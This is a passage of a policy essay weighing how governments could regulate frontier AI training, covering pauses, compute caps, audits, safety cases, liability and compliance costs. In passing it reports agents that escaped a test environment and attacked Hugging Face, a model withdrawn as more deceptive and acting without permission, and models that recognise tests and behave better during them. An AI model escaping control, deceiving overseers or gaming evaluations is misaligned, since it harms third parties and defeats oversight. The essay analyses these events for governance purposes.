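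In both cases, OpenAI decided when to stop, what to stop and when to restart. It has since set out more of the procedure. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September, says structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". Several senior managers would review the documentation, and each should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Training would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

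Giving each manager a veto makes it easier to stop a run, but all the managers work for the company that wants the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that an internal advisory group may review safety decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. None of these people has to answer to a government. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the September guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning. They leave out internal and external deployment.

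A statute that ordered a "pause in training" would have to define which uses of a model must stop. If it covered only the computations that change a model's parameters, the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have continued, because they were running as part of an evaluation. A ban on all use of frontier models would also stop the experiments a company needs to find and repair the fault. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first, and a legal order could make a similar exception for such work. Companies would then have a reason to label more of their work safety research.

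Stopping a run also doesn't remove the output the model has already produced. OpenAI's guidelines call for records of where a misaligned model's output has gone, for example into training data or scores for another model's answers. Without these records, a company could shut down the faulty model and continue training others on its mistakes.

A law that applied only at release could keep an unsafe model from the public, but it would not govern what the developer did with the model next. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and took actions without asking permission. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the cancellation was separate from the training pause and that OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for more reinforcement learning.

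### A cap on training

A cap would forbid any training run above a set amount of compute, whatever the developer could show about its safety. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, explains why a government might need one. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and his argument starts from the difference between training a model and running it:

1. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, most of them in large data centres that governments can find. Running the finished model may take only a few.
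2. The weights of the top open models total about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.
3. Training creates many copies across many chips, and developers save intermediate versions as they go. Even if a developer deleted them all, it could not prove this to a rival government.
4. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would therefore have to watch every small group of chips that could run it. Preventing its training would be much easier.

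Suppose a model takes 50,000 chips to train and eight to run. The training chips could then run 6,250 copies, and an inspector trying to rule out secret use would have to look for groups of eight chips instead of 50,000.

Under the regime Barnett describes, governments would ban training runs above the cap, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and inspect one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models. The ban would at first affect only a few very large projects, but governments would have to lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. To make the restraint last more than a few months, they would also need to restrict research that makes AI more capable in general.

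One objection to a cap is that it forbids training runs that nobody has shown to be dangerous. Barnett accepts that nobody knows before training what a model will be able to do, or where the point of no return lies. He takes this as a reason to act early, since a clear warning might come too late. The same uncertainty is also a reason to expect that a cap would block many harmless runs.

Barnett's point about deletion gives a regulator reason to raise its estimate of the loss, but not its estimate of the probability that the next run is dangerous. If the loss was already far above the benefit, and a government's inability to undo a mistake makes it ten times greater, the probability needed to justify a ban falls to about a tenth of what it was. Someone who thinks the probability is one in a million can still accept everything Barnett says about chips and oppose a cap.

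Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model is also very broad. It includes models that could substantially help to build a more dangerous one, and models that someone could modify for that purpose. The regime would let people keep using existing models because he assumes they fall outside the definition. But companies already use AI in their research, and officials could disagree about how much help is "substantial". If a current model meets the definition, capping future training is not enough, and governments already face the harder task of controlling how people use existing models.

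A cap would also require governments to trust their inspections. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even that might fail. Barnett points out that a few factories produce nearly all advanced AI chips, and that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He grants that his measures are less useful to governments that would accept much lower assurance. Within one country, inspectors with access to a company's records and the power to prosecute could provide some of that assurance, even if they could never prove that every copy was gone.

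Barnett wants governments to track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, develop ways to tell training from other computing, and require companies to report on their models' abilities and on incidents. He does not recommend an immediate halt. The objection about harmless runs is much weaker against these steps, because a government could take them without deciding that any particular run was dangerous. They would still burden small buyers, since Barnett also suggests limiting their direct chip purchases and offering them cloud access instead.

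### When a model helps to build its successor

Some proposals would restrict recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. The fear is that development could become too fast for people to supervise. Lorica asks whether a ban would cover a coding agent that improves a company's training software, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results. He doubts that a ban would prohibit anything definite unless that question has a clear answer.

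The table applies four invented wordings to three uses of AI inside a company. In the first, a coding assistant suggests a faster way to load training data, and an engineer reads the change and accepts it. In the second, an agent tries 500 settings on small models and reports which worked best. In the third, a self-directed research agent chooses a question, runs its own experiments and decides what goes into the next frontier model.

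| The rule restricts... | Coding assistant | Automated experiment | Self-directed research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI to develop another AI system | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Fully autonomous self-improvement | Not covered | Not covered, since a person set the task | Covered only if no person approves anything |
| Using AI to improve the process that produces later improvements | Unclear | Unclear | Covered |
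| Letting AI start large training runs or change training code without a person's approval | Not covered | Covered only if the runs are large | Covered |

The first wording would restrict much of the industry's ordinary work, including reinforcement learning in which one model scores another's answers. The second is close to a position OpenAI has taken. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company as saying that "fully autonomous" self-improvement is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely. A company could avoid such a rule by having an employee approve the agent's plan once a week.

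The third wording follows Lorica's distinction between a bounded improvement and one that improves the process for making further improvements. In software, one change can be both. For example, faster training code is a bounded improvement to one program that also speeds up every later experiment.

The fourth wording is easier to enforce because officials can check computer permissions and records of who approved what. A minimum run size would exclude small experiments. The rule would still depend on people reading what they approve. An engineer who must review 400 changes in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and may approve most without understanding them. The rule would also exempt coding assistants, even if they sped up research as much as a self-directed agent would.

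Another option is to require a company to test a model before using it to develop successors, which avoids the need to define self-improvement. Lorica considers this more practical, though he asks who would set the criteria and doubts that the company's own assessment would be enough. He is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use first, because public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to research tools and training systems. Such a requirement would also expose the public to a new model before its developer could use it for research, which is a poor choice if the model might be dangerous no matter who uses it.

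## What should a developer have to do or prove?

A building inspector can require a steel beam of a certain thickness because engineers know how much weight it will hold, but no agreed method shows that a given training process will produce a safe model. A legislator who writes a precise duty may therefore require the wrong thing. Suppose a 2024 law had required developers to check that their chatbots refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The models behind the July break-ins could have passed, because that check doesn't cover escaping from a test environment. A vague duty avoids that mistake but may require very little. If a law requires "reasonable" precautions, every company will call its own practices reasonable, and judges have no earlier cases on frontier training to guide them.

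In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) ask whether complying with any proposed duty would reduce the harm at a feasible cost, and whether compliance is even possible. For example, a law could order companies to watermark text written by a model, but experts dispute whether that can be done reliably. Guha and colleagues conclude that governments should not rush into heavy regulation. Their two questions are also useful for comparing duties, which differ greatly in how easy it is to detect a violation.

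| Duty | Legal example | What a violation looks like | Who could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan and follow it | California SB 53 | The company skips a test it promised | Employees, auditors |
| Report serious incidents | The three state laws, FRONTIER Act | An agent escapes and the company tells no one | Employees, the victim |
| Undergo outside audits | Illinois SB 315 from 2028, FRONTIER Act | The company withholds records | The auditor |
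| Keep risk below a number | None in the US frontier laws; aircraft certification | The chance of catastrophe exceeds the limit | Nobody, with present methods |
| Make a safety case | None in the US frontier laws; British offshore oil | A step in the argument is false or unsupported | Expert reviewers |

### Plans that companies write for themselves

SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety plans. The law firm Akerman compares the similar duty in Illinois to securities law, which requires companies to disclose facts to investors but doesn't require the shares to be a good buy. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around such plans and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

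If the law requires developers to keep their own safety promises, legislators don't have to specify the right precautions. A company that promises to test whether each model can help people make biological weapons, and then releases one untested, has broken the law regardless of what the test would have shown. An employee could prove the violation with two dated documents.

But the company also decides how much its plan promises. One plan might say that two outside biologists will make at least 500 attempts to get dangerous advice from a model before staff may use it. Another might say only that the company will "assess biological risk using appropriate methods". The second promise is much harder to break, so a penalty for breaking promises encourages companies to make vague ones. Singer and colleagues, in their Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, list the level of detail in these plans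 among the choices that will shape California's system for years. A company can also legally weaken its plan if it publishes the new version with a justification.

New York's original RAISE Act included a stricter duty. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised it for requiring reasonable safeguards and forbidding companies to release models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. The state would have had a case against a company that kept all its promises but had promised too little. A court would also have had to decide which risks are unreasonable. New York later amended the Act, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the result as harmonised with California's rules.

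The FRONTIER Act would deal with empty plans by having a new Commerce Department official set minimum requirements. The official would need to know what a good plan contains and have staff to read the plans. The bill's registration fees would cover only the cost of the register, and a LessWrong post criticizes the bill under the title *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*.

### Reports of what went wrong

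A company can report an incident without understanding its cause, so this duty depends less on scientific knowledge than the others do. The difficulty is defining an incident. California counts a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. The FRONTIER Act, in the text on Representative Lori Trahan's website, counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model. The developer would have 72 hours to report after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

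The July break-in would probably have met this definition, but a report would have been more useful in late May, when OpenAI staff first noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity. The bill does not define "loss of control", so a company could have classed that activity as a bug. Regulators could prevent this by listing observable events, such as an agent reaching the internet from a system that is supposed to be closed.

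If a company fails to report an incident, outsiders are unlikely to notice unless the incident has a victim, so employees are the most likely source of information. The FRONTIER Act would let anyone send the government a confidential report. But *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the Act omits the whistleblower protections in the sponsors' earlier draft, so an engineer could lose her job for reporting her employer.

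### What an auditor can check

From 2028, Illinois will require annual outside audits of large developers, and Dunne (2026) notes that no other US jurisdiction requires them. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would need an auditor to confirm that they follow their own plans, and very large ones would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether their safety practices are adequate. OpenAI supports mandatory outside audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

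Auditors can already check whether a company is following its plan. They can compare the tests it promised with its computer logs, rerun a sample of the tests, and check whether the published summary matches the raw results. They can find out who had access to the weights, how long staff took to answer each alarm, and whether a manager approved a model before or after the test results arrived. They can also put an agent on a supposedly isolated machine and see whether it gets out. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring through similar work, without having to know whether its models were safe.

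Judging whether the practices are adequate is much harder. The FRONTIER Act requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. An auditor could therefore approve a model with $50 billion in expected benefits and a 4 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, since the expected loss is $40 billion. If the expected benefits were $5 billion, the chance of the same disaster would have to be below 0.5 percent. The more benefit a company can persuade its auditor to expect, the more risk it may impose on people who may not share in that benefit. The auditor would also have to estimate the probability of disaster, and experts' estimates span a hundredfold range.

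The bill also leaves unclear what happens after a bad result. The developer would have 14 days to tell the auditor how it will respond, and the auditor would have another seven to give an opinion on that response. The developer would then have to include the opinion in a report to the Commerce Department. The bill sets fines for refusing access or misleading officials, but it does not clearly penalise a developer that receives a poor assessment and carries on. Later regulations would determine when corrections become mandatory. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this model of independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

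The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar weakness in another proposed framework. Companies would have to submit models to CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to test on time. The Institute adds that with about five frontier companies to assess, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. A Senate bill described by Biometric Update would go further by making participation in a federal testing programme a condition of deployment.

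Private auditors also have a reason to please the companies that hire them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The experiment randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely pass a factory than auditors the factories chose, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

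The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft federal bill both forbid tying an auditor's pay to the result, but the developer still pays under both. The FRONTIER Act also lets the developer choose the auditor. It does give auditors one strong incentive to be honest, because the government could revoke an auditor's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. But licensed auditors would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Gujarat's reforms would be easy to copy with so few developers, and they would address both the choice of auditor and the fee.

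### Why a clean test proves little

An auditor who wants to know whether the model itself is dangerous has to rely on tests, which are much better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. If a model misbehaves at a rate *r* per run, the chance of seeing nothing in *n* independent runs is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives a rule of thumb that statisticians use widely:

*n* ≈ 3/*r*

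A tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one run in 1,000. If the limit is one in 10 million, the tester needs about 30 million runs without a failure. Anthropic searched its own records and found roughly one real break-in per 47,000 test runs. At that rate, a company that ran 1,000 tests would have a 98 percent chance of seeing none.

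This arithmetic assumes that the test resembles real use. The main model behind the July attack was far less prone to hacking when set up like the public ChatGPT product, so a company that tested only that setup would get a reassuring result that did not apply to its research systems. Similarly, a test of what a model can do gives only a minimum for its ability, because a more skilled user may get useful advice about a pathogen where the tester failed.

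A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* compares this to Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and reduced the car's pollution during them. An AI model can do this without anyone having told it to. Suppose a model normally misbehaves in one run in 1,000, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those. Testers would see one failure in 10,000 runs, and repeating the same test would not correct this underestimate.

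Tests also become less informative when companies train towards them. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general pattern in 1975, in which people who know how they will be judged work on the measure instead of the thing it measures. The essay gives the example of GPT-4, whose developers disclosed that its training data included questions from several standard tests.

Taking a test does not change a model's parameters. A model adapts to a test only if the developer trains on the results or uses them to choose between versions, so the essay goes too far in claiming that there is no step between evaluation and adaptation. But choosing alone can do a lot of damage. If a company trains 20 dangerous versions of a model, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly passing a test, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will pass. An auditor should therefore ask how many versions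 the company tested, and should keep some tests secret until the company has made its choice.

Regulators could also check whether earlier tests predicted how models behaved after release. According to a US National Institute of Standards and Technology report cited in the essay, methods for monitoring AI after release are much less developed than methods for testing it beforehand. Without that monitoring, a regulator cannot tell whether models that passed the tests comfortably went on to behave better than models that barely passed.

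### A limit on risk

Aviation authorities set numerical limits on catastrophic risk. US guidance for airliners calls for a chance of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour for any failure that would destroy the aircraft. Engineers calculate this chance from the failure rates of the parts, because no manufacturer can fly a prototype for the three billion hours needed to prove it. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

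AI developers cannot do the same calculation because a model has no separate parts with known failure rates. Its safeguards are often not independent either. If one copy of a model monitors another, a weakness in the model may affect both. Even in aviation, the calculation depends on assumptions about what can go wrong. Before two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly if a flight-control system activated by mistake.

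A legislature could still limit the risk to one in a million by law, but nobody could prove that a company had broken the law by running a risk of, say, 1 in 500,000. The company's own estimate would settle most cases. Limits on events that inspectors can count, such as the share of simulated escapes that a company's monitoring misses, would be easier to enforce. But they would cover only part of the danger, and companies would learn to do well on the simulations.

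### An argument that others can attack

In a safety case, the operator states a claim, such as "this platform is acceptably safe to run", divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A single number is not required. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms in 1992, after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people. The regulator must accept the case before the platform may operate.

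For an OpenAI hacking test, the main claim might be that agents cannot affect any computer outside the test. That depends on at least three smaller claims: the network blocks outside connections, no internal service lets agents get around the block, and staff will stop an escape within an hour. A reviewer who had seen these claims before the July break-in could have asked OpenAI to prove each one, for example by having a skilled team attack the internal services. Under an ordinary safety plan, OpenAI might have had to show only that it had a monitoring policy.

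*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several ways to argue that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe. A developer can argue that the system is incapable of causing one, that outside controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy enough not to try. The first argument becomes harder to make as models become more capable. The third needs evidence about what a model would do in situations nobody has tested, which is where evaluations are weakest. For now, the most convincing cases will rely on containment and control.

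Even a good case that a system is safe can be fragile. If it depends on five independent assumptions that are each 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that they all hold is only 77 percent. Such a case cannot support a claim that the risk is one in a million, even though a false assumption would not necessarily lead to disaster.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had missed the hazard because they assumed an aircraft that had flown for decades was safe. An AI law could reduce this problem by funding an independent team to look for errors and requiring publication of the objections the developer failed to answer. OpenAI treats a full safety case as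 an aspiration, so a law that required one for every training run might stop frontier training or lead regulators to accept weak arguments. A narrower duty to make the case for containment before high-risk training would be more realistic.

### Letting courts set the price

Liability offers a way to avoid specifying precautions at all. The law makes a company pay for the harm it causes, and the company decides how to prevent it. The economist Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), identified four conditions that determine whether this works better than regulation:

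| Condition | Favours | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Companies know more than regulators about the risk and how to reduce it | Liability | Largely true, though neither can estimate the chance of catastrophe |
| Companies could not pay for all the harm | Regulation | True of the largest disasters |
| Companies might escape being sued | Regulation | Likely when the cause is hard to trace |
| Regulation costs more to administer than lawsuits | Liability | Less important with so few developers |

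Suppose a company with $20 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Society's expected loss is $10 billion, but the company's is at most $200 million, because it cannot lose more than it owns. It would refuse to spend $300 million on a precaution that eliminated the risk. If victims could trace only one disaster in five to the company, its expected loss would fall to $40 million. Tracing would be especially hard after a biological attack, because investigators might never learn that the attacker had used a model, or which one.

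Liability works much better for smaller accidents. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked, OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, and OpenAI could afford to pay. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts use such cases to deter larger disasters, by adding punitive damages for the uninsurable catastrophe that the same conduct might have caused. Companies would then pay while they still could. But a judge would have to estimate the probability of that catastrophe, and would face the same disagreement among experts as a regulator.

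Shavell concluded that society should often use liability and regulation together, and the Institute for Security and Technology treats liability for severe harms as a backstop for other duties. Liability can penalise careless conduct that no rule covers. Regulation can require companies to take precautions against disasters too large for them to pay for, and to keep records that help victims prove what happened.

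### Whether insurers could do the regulating

Lawmakers could respond to the problem of limited assets by requiring developers to buy insurance. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has reasons to inspect its customers, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. But insured companies have less reason to be careful, an effect economists call moral hazard. Cristian Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he says it did not fund the research.

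In other industries, some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, while others have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to complete checklists and hide information. Trout thinks insurance could help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people who are not the developer's customers, because market pressure does little to prevent those. He recommends an insurance mandate limited to catastrophic risks and a single specialised insurer, ideally one that the major developers own together. He would not let a developer meet the mandate through an insurer that it owned alone, because it would then be insuring itself.

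Joint ownership of the insurer would give each developer a reason to watch the others, because they would share the cost of an accident. It would help less with the shortage of data. An AI insurer would have no past catastrophes to study, whereas a car insurer can set prices using millions of crashes, so it would have to rely on near misses and expert judgement. The insurer's funds would also be limited. If its policies paid at most $10 billion, it would have little more financial reason to prevent a $1 trillion accident than a $10 billion one. Insurance could strengthen inspections, but the public would still bear the largest losses.

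### Who can order a halt

The duties described so far let a developer continue until it breaks a rule or causes harm. A government may also want to stop a particular model quickly. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic's draft would give the final decision to a judge.

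| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders the halt | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Size of the feared harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Source of the danger | Several types of weapon, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes, or evading control | A biological weapon, a cyberattack, or evading control |
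| Can other federal officials order a halt? | Not on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk | No |

CNA takes its account of Anthropic's draft from a Politico report. CNA also quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary issue a first order, lasting up to 45 days, on a preliminary judgement, and without advance notice in the most urgent cases. The company could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to justify the order with adequate evidence. A final order would require a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new one. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day for disobeying an order.

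Courts could hear only constitutional claims against the first order until the Secretary issued a final one. A mistaken order could halt a company for weeks before a judge considered it. Anthropic's draft protects companies better against such mistakes, but under it officials would have to persuade a judge while the danger continued. Letting the Secretary order a halt of a few days, but requiring a judge's approval to extend it, would reduce both problems.

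The meaning of "imminent" may matter as much as who decides. Suppose tests show that an unreleased model can help a beginner make a pathogen, but nobody is known to be planning an attack. A judge applying Anthropic's draft might find that no catastrophe is imminent. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of disaster. Read literally, this would let the Secretary act when the risk is present, even if the disaster isn't close. A company would surely argue that the disaster itself has to be close.

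Neither power would clearly have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The agents had evaded OpenAI's control and were carrying out a cyberattack, but the known damage was far below $1 billion. Officials would have had to show that the same conduct threatened something far worse. An order to contain an escaped agent could reasonably have a lower threshold than an order to shut down a model, because it burdens the company much less.

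In June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, CNA reports. It used export controls, which are meant to limit foreign access to sensitive goods and technology, rather than a law written for halting frontier models. Officials can use export controls quickly, and Congress has exempted most decisions made under them from the usual procedures and court review. But export-control law does not require officials to find that a model could cause a catastrophe, or to say what the developer must fix before it can resume.

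Both federal proposals would restrict that kind of improvisation. Under the FRONTIER Act, a halt based substantially on imminent catastrophic risk would be unenforceable unless it followed the Act's procedure, though officials might still use export controls by citing foreign policy or national security. Anthropic's draft, as CNA describes it, bars other federal officials from suspending models at all. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that clause, but the clause also has a public justification. Officials who can stop a model without giving reasons could use that power against a company they dislike, and the Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. But if Congress makes one emergency power exclusive and sets its threshold too high, officials will have no way to stop a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

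## What does regulation cost in innovation?

Arguments about how much AI rules hurt innovation usually mix four effects. Companies spend money and staff time on compliance. Customers wait longer for better models. Some projects never start because investors decide the rules make them unprofitable. And companies the rules don't cover, at home or abroad, may overtake those they do.

Adding all four counts some losses twice. If a delayed company's customers buy from a rival instead, they lose less from the delay, and the rival's gain offsets part of the company's loss. But the country that made the rule is still worse off if the rival is foreign.

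The costs also differ greatly in size. Suppose a new model is worth $300 million a month more to its users than the one it replaces. A report that takes 1,000 hours at $100 an hour costs $100,000. A review that delays the release by a month costs users $300 million, 3,000 times as much, even if the paperwork is the same.

| Rule | Compliance spending | Delay | Projects never started | Advantage to rivals |
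|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and published plans | Staff time | None | Few | Little, unless secrets leak |
| Annual audit | Fees and staff time | None, if work continues during the audit | Perhaps some at companies near the threshold | Little |
| Approval before release | Preparing evidence | Length of the review | Those that investors doubt will pass | Rivals sell first |
| Licence before training | Preparing evidence, plus security | Length of the review | More, especially by newcomers | Rivals train first |
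| Cap on training | Small | As long as the cap lasts | Every run above the cap | Large, if rivals have no cap |

### What companies would spend on compliance

The best-known European estimates concern products such as hiring software, not frontier training. According to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the European Commission estimated in its impact assessment that the draft AI Act would add 6 to 10 percent to the cost of investing in high-risk systems. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites higher figures of up to €400,000 for some systems and as much as 17 percent of development costs. Researchers at CEPS, a think tank that worked on the study behind the 17 percent figure, later explained that it applies only to companies that don't already meet any of the requirements. The Commission's draft also had no chapter on general-purpose models; legislators added one later.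 The 17 percent figure was not estimated for frontier developers, so it does not show that regulation would add $170 million to a $1 billion research budget.

In the United States, the closest official estimate is for the Commerce Department's abandoned reporting rule. In its Federal Register (2024) notice, the department estimated that the rule would cover between zero and 15 companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, divided the hours among 15 companies and got 333 hours each. He also reports that the US Chamber of Commerce and a technology trade group told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company guessed that the rule would cost each company $570,000 to $815,500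 a year.

In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several chatbots to read New York's RAISE Act and estimate how many hours compliance would take. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. These figures are closer to informed guesses than to measurements, and they describe the bill as it stood in June 2025, before New York amended it.

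The next table converts hours to dollars at $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers in a California cost study, and compares each estimate with a $1 billion research budget.

| Estimate | Cost per company | Share of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce rule, official hours split 15 ways | $34,000 | 0.003% |
| Commerce rule, the payments executive | $570,000 to $815,500 | 0.06% to 0.08% |
| RAISE Act bill, chatbots, first year | $108,000 to $283,000 | 0.01% to 0.03% |
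| EU AI Act, one high-risk system | Up to €400,000 | About 0.05% |

Even if the highest estimate for New York were ten times too low and the company paid contractors $395 an hour, compliance would still cost $11 million, or about 1 percent of the budget. Belfield expected compliance to cost a small fraction of what frontier development costs, and that looks right for reporting duties.

The cost is less clear for duties that require precautions. OpenAI needs roughly 20 percent more computing power to monitor its models, and no estimate in the table includes anything like that. If a law made every developer monitor its agents this closely, the computing would cost far more than the reports. But the law would add only the cost of monitoring that developers wouldn't have done anyway.

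Officials must also be paid to run a licensing system. A proposed California ballot measure would create a commission that certifies frontier companies every year and could, in limited circumstances, delay them from expanding their systems' capabilities. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expects the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by fees on the companies. The annual fee could reach 0.5 percent of a company's California revenue, so a company that earned $4 billion there would pay up to $20 million. The analysts could not say whether companies would move research out of the state.

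Estimates in the billions come from rules that cover many more businesses than a frontier law, which covers perhaps ten companies. Rinehart discusses California's privacy regulations, under which as many as 52,326 businesses would have to assess risks to personal data. At 120 hours per business and a blended wage of $56.40 an hour, the assessments would cost $354 million in the first year. Rinehart's ten-year totals also appear to contain an arithmetic error. He puts the official cost of these assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion, but the yearly figures he quotes, discounted at his 2 percent rate, add up to about $0.5 billion to $0.7 billion.

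Crenshaw, who writes for the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection that a Colorado law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output. That law deals with discrimination by automated systems, so the projection is not evidence of what regulating training would cost.

### The $600 billion claim

The largest number in this debate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, gets there in three steps:

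1. Federal agencies will spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. AI already makes its users 15 percent more productive, and preemption would raise adoption by 20 percent. Multiplying the two gives a 3 percent saving, or $39 billion.
2. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, forecasts that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. Wagener converts this to $659 billion of extra output in that year, with smaller amounts in earlier years.
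3. The government collects 17.3 percent of GDP in revenue. Applied to the extra output, this yields $561 billion over ten years.

Nearly all of the total comes from the second step, which counts the whole economic gain from AI as a benefit of preemption. Wagener's table compares an official forecast of GDP with "GDP With Federal Preemption", and the two differ by Penn Wharton's estimate of everything AI will add. The calculation is therefore correct only if AI would add nothing to GDP while state laws remained in force. Wagener's first step contradicts this, because it cites a 15 percent gain that American workers were already getting under those laws.

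His first step also suggests a better estimate. If preemption raised adoption by 20 percent, it would account for one sixth of the gain under preemption, because the other five sixths would have happened anyway.

| Share of AI's gain that state laws would prevent | Extra federal revenue, 2026 to 2035 |
|---|---|
| 100% (CCIA's assumption) | $561 billion |
| 17% (adoption rises by 20 percent) | $94 billion |
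| 5% | $28 billion |
| 1% | $6 billion |

Nobody has measured which row is right. Wagener assumed the 20 percent, and no study he cites supports it.

Penn Wharton, whose forecast he used, had already estimated that AI could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years, though it warned that it was too early to say, according to Knowledge at Wharton. That figure covers all of AI's effects, yet it is well below the $561 billion that CCIA attributes to preemption. Official forecasts also now include part of the gain from AI. Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* notes that in 2026 the Congressional Budget Office added 0.1 percentage points a year to its forecast of productivity growth because of AI.

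Revenue may not rise in step with GDP either. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) describes a model by Yale researchers in which a slow boost from AI leaves federal revenue in 2030 almost unchanged. Rapid growth adds $216 billion that year, even with workers receiving a smaller share of income. CCIA's figure for 2030, $47 billion, falls between the two. It is a reasonable guess at AI's effect on revenue, but not at the effect of preemption.

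Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had estimated the saving at up to $269 billion. It assumed that AI would add a flat $120 billion to output each year. In November, Wagener let the gain build up over the decade, which raised the projected tax revenue from $204 billion to $561 billion. Neither revenue calculation used any information about the state laws.

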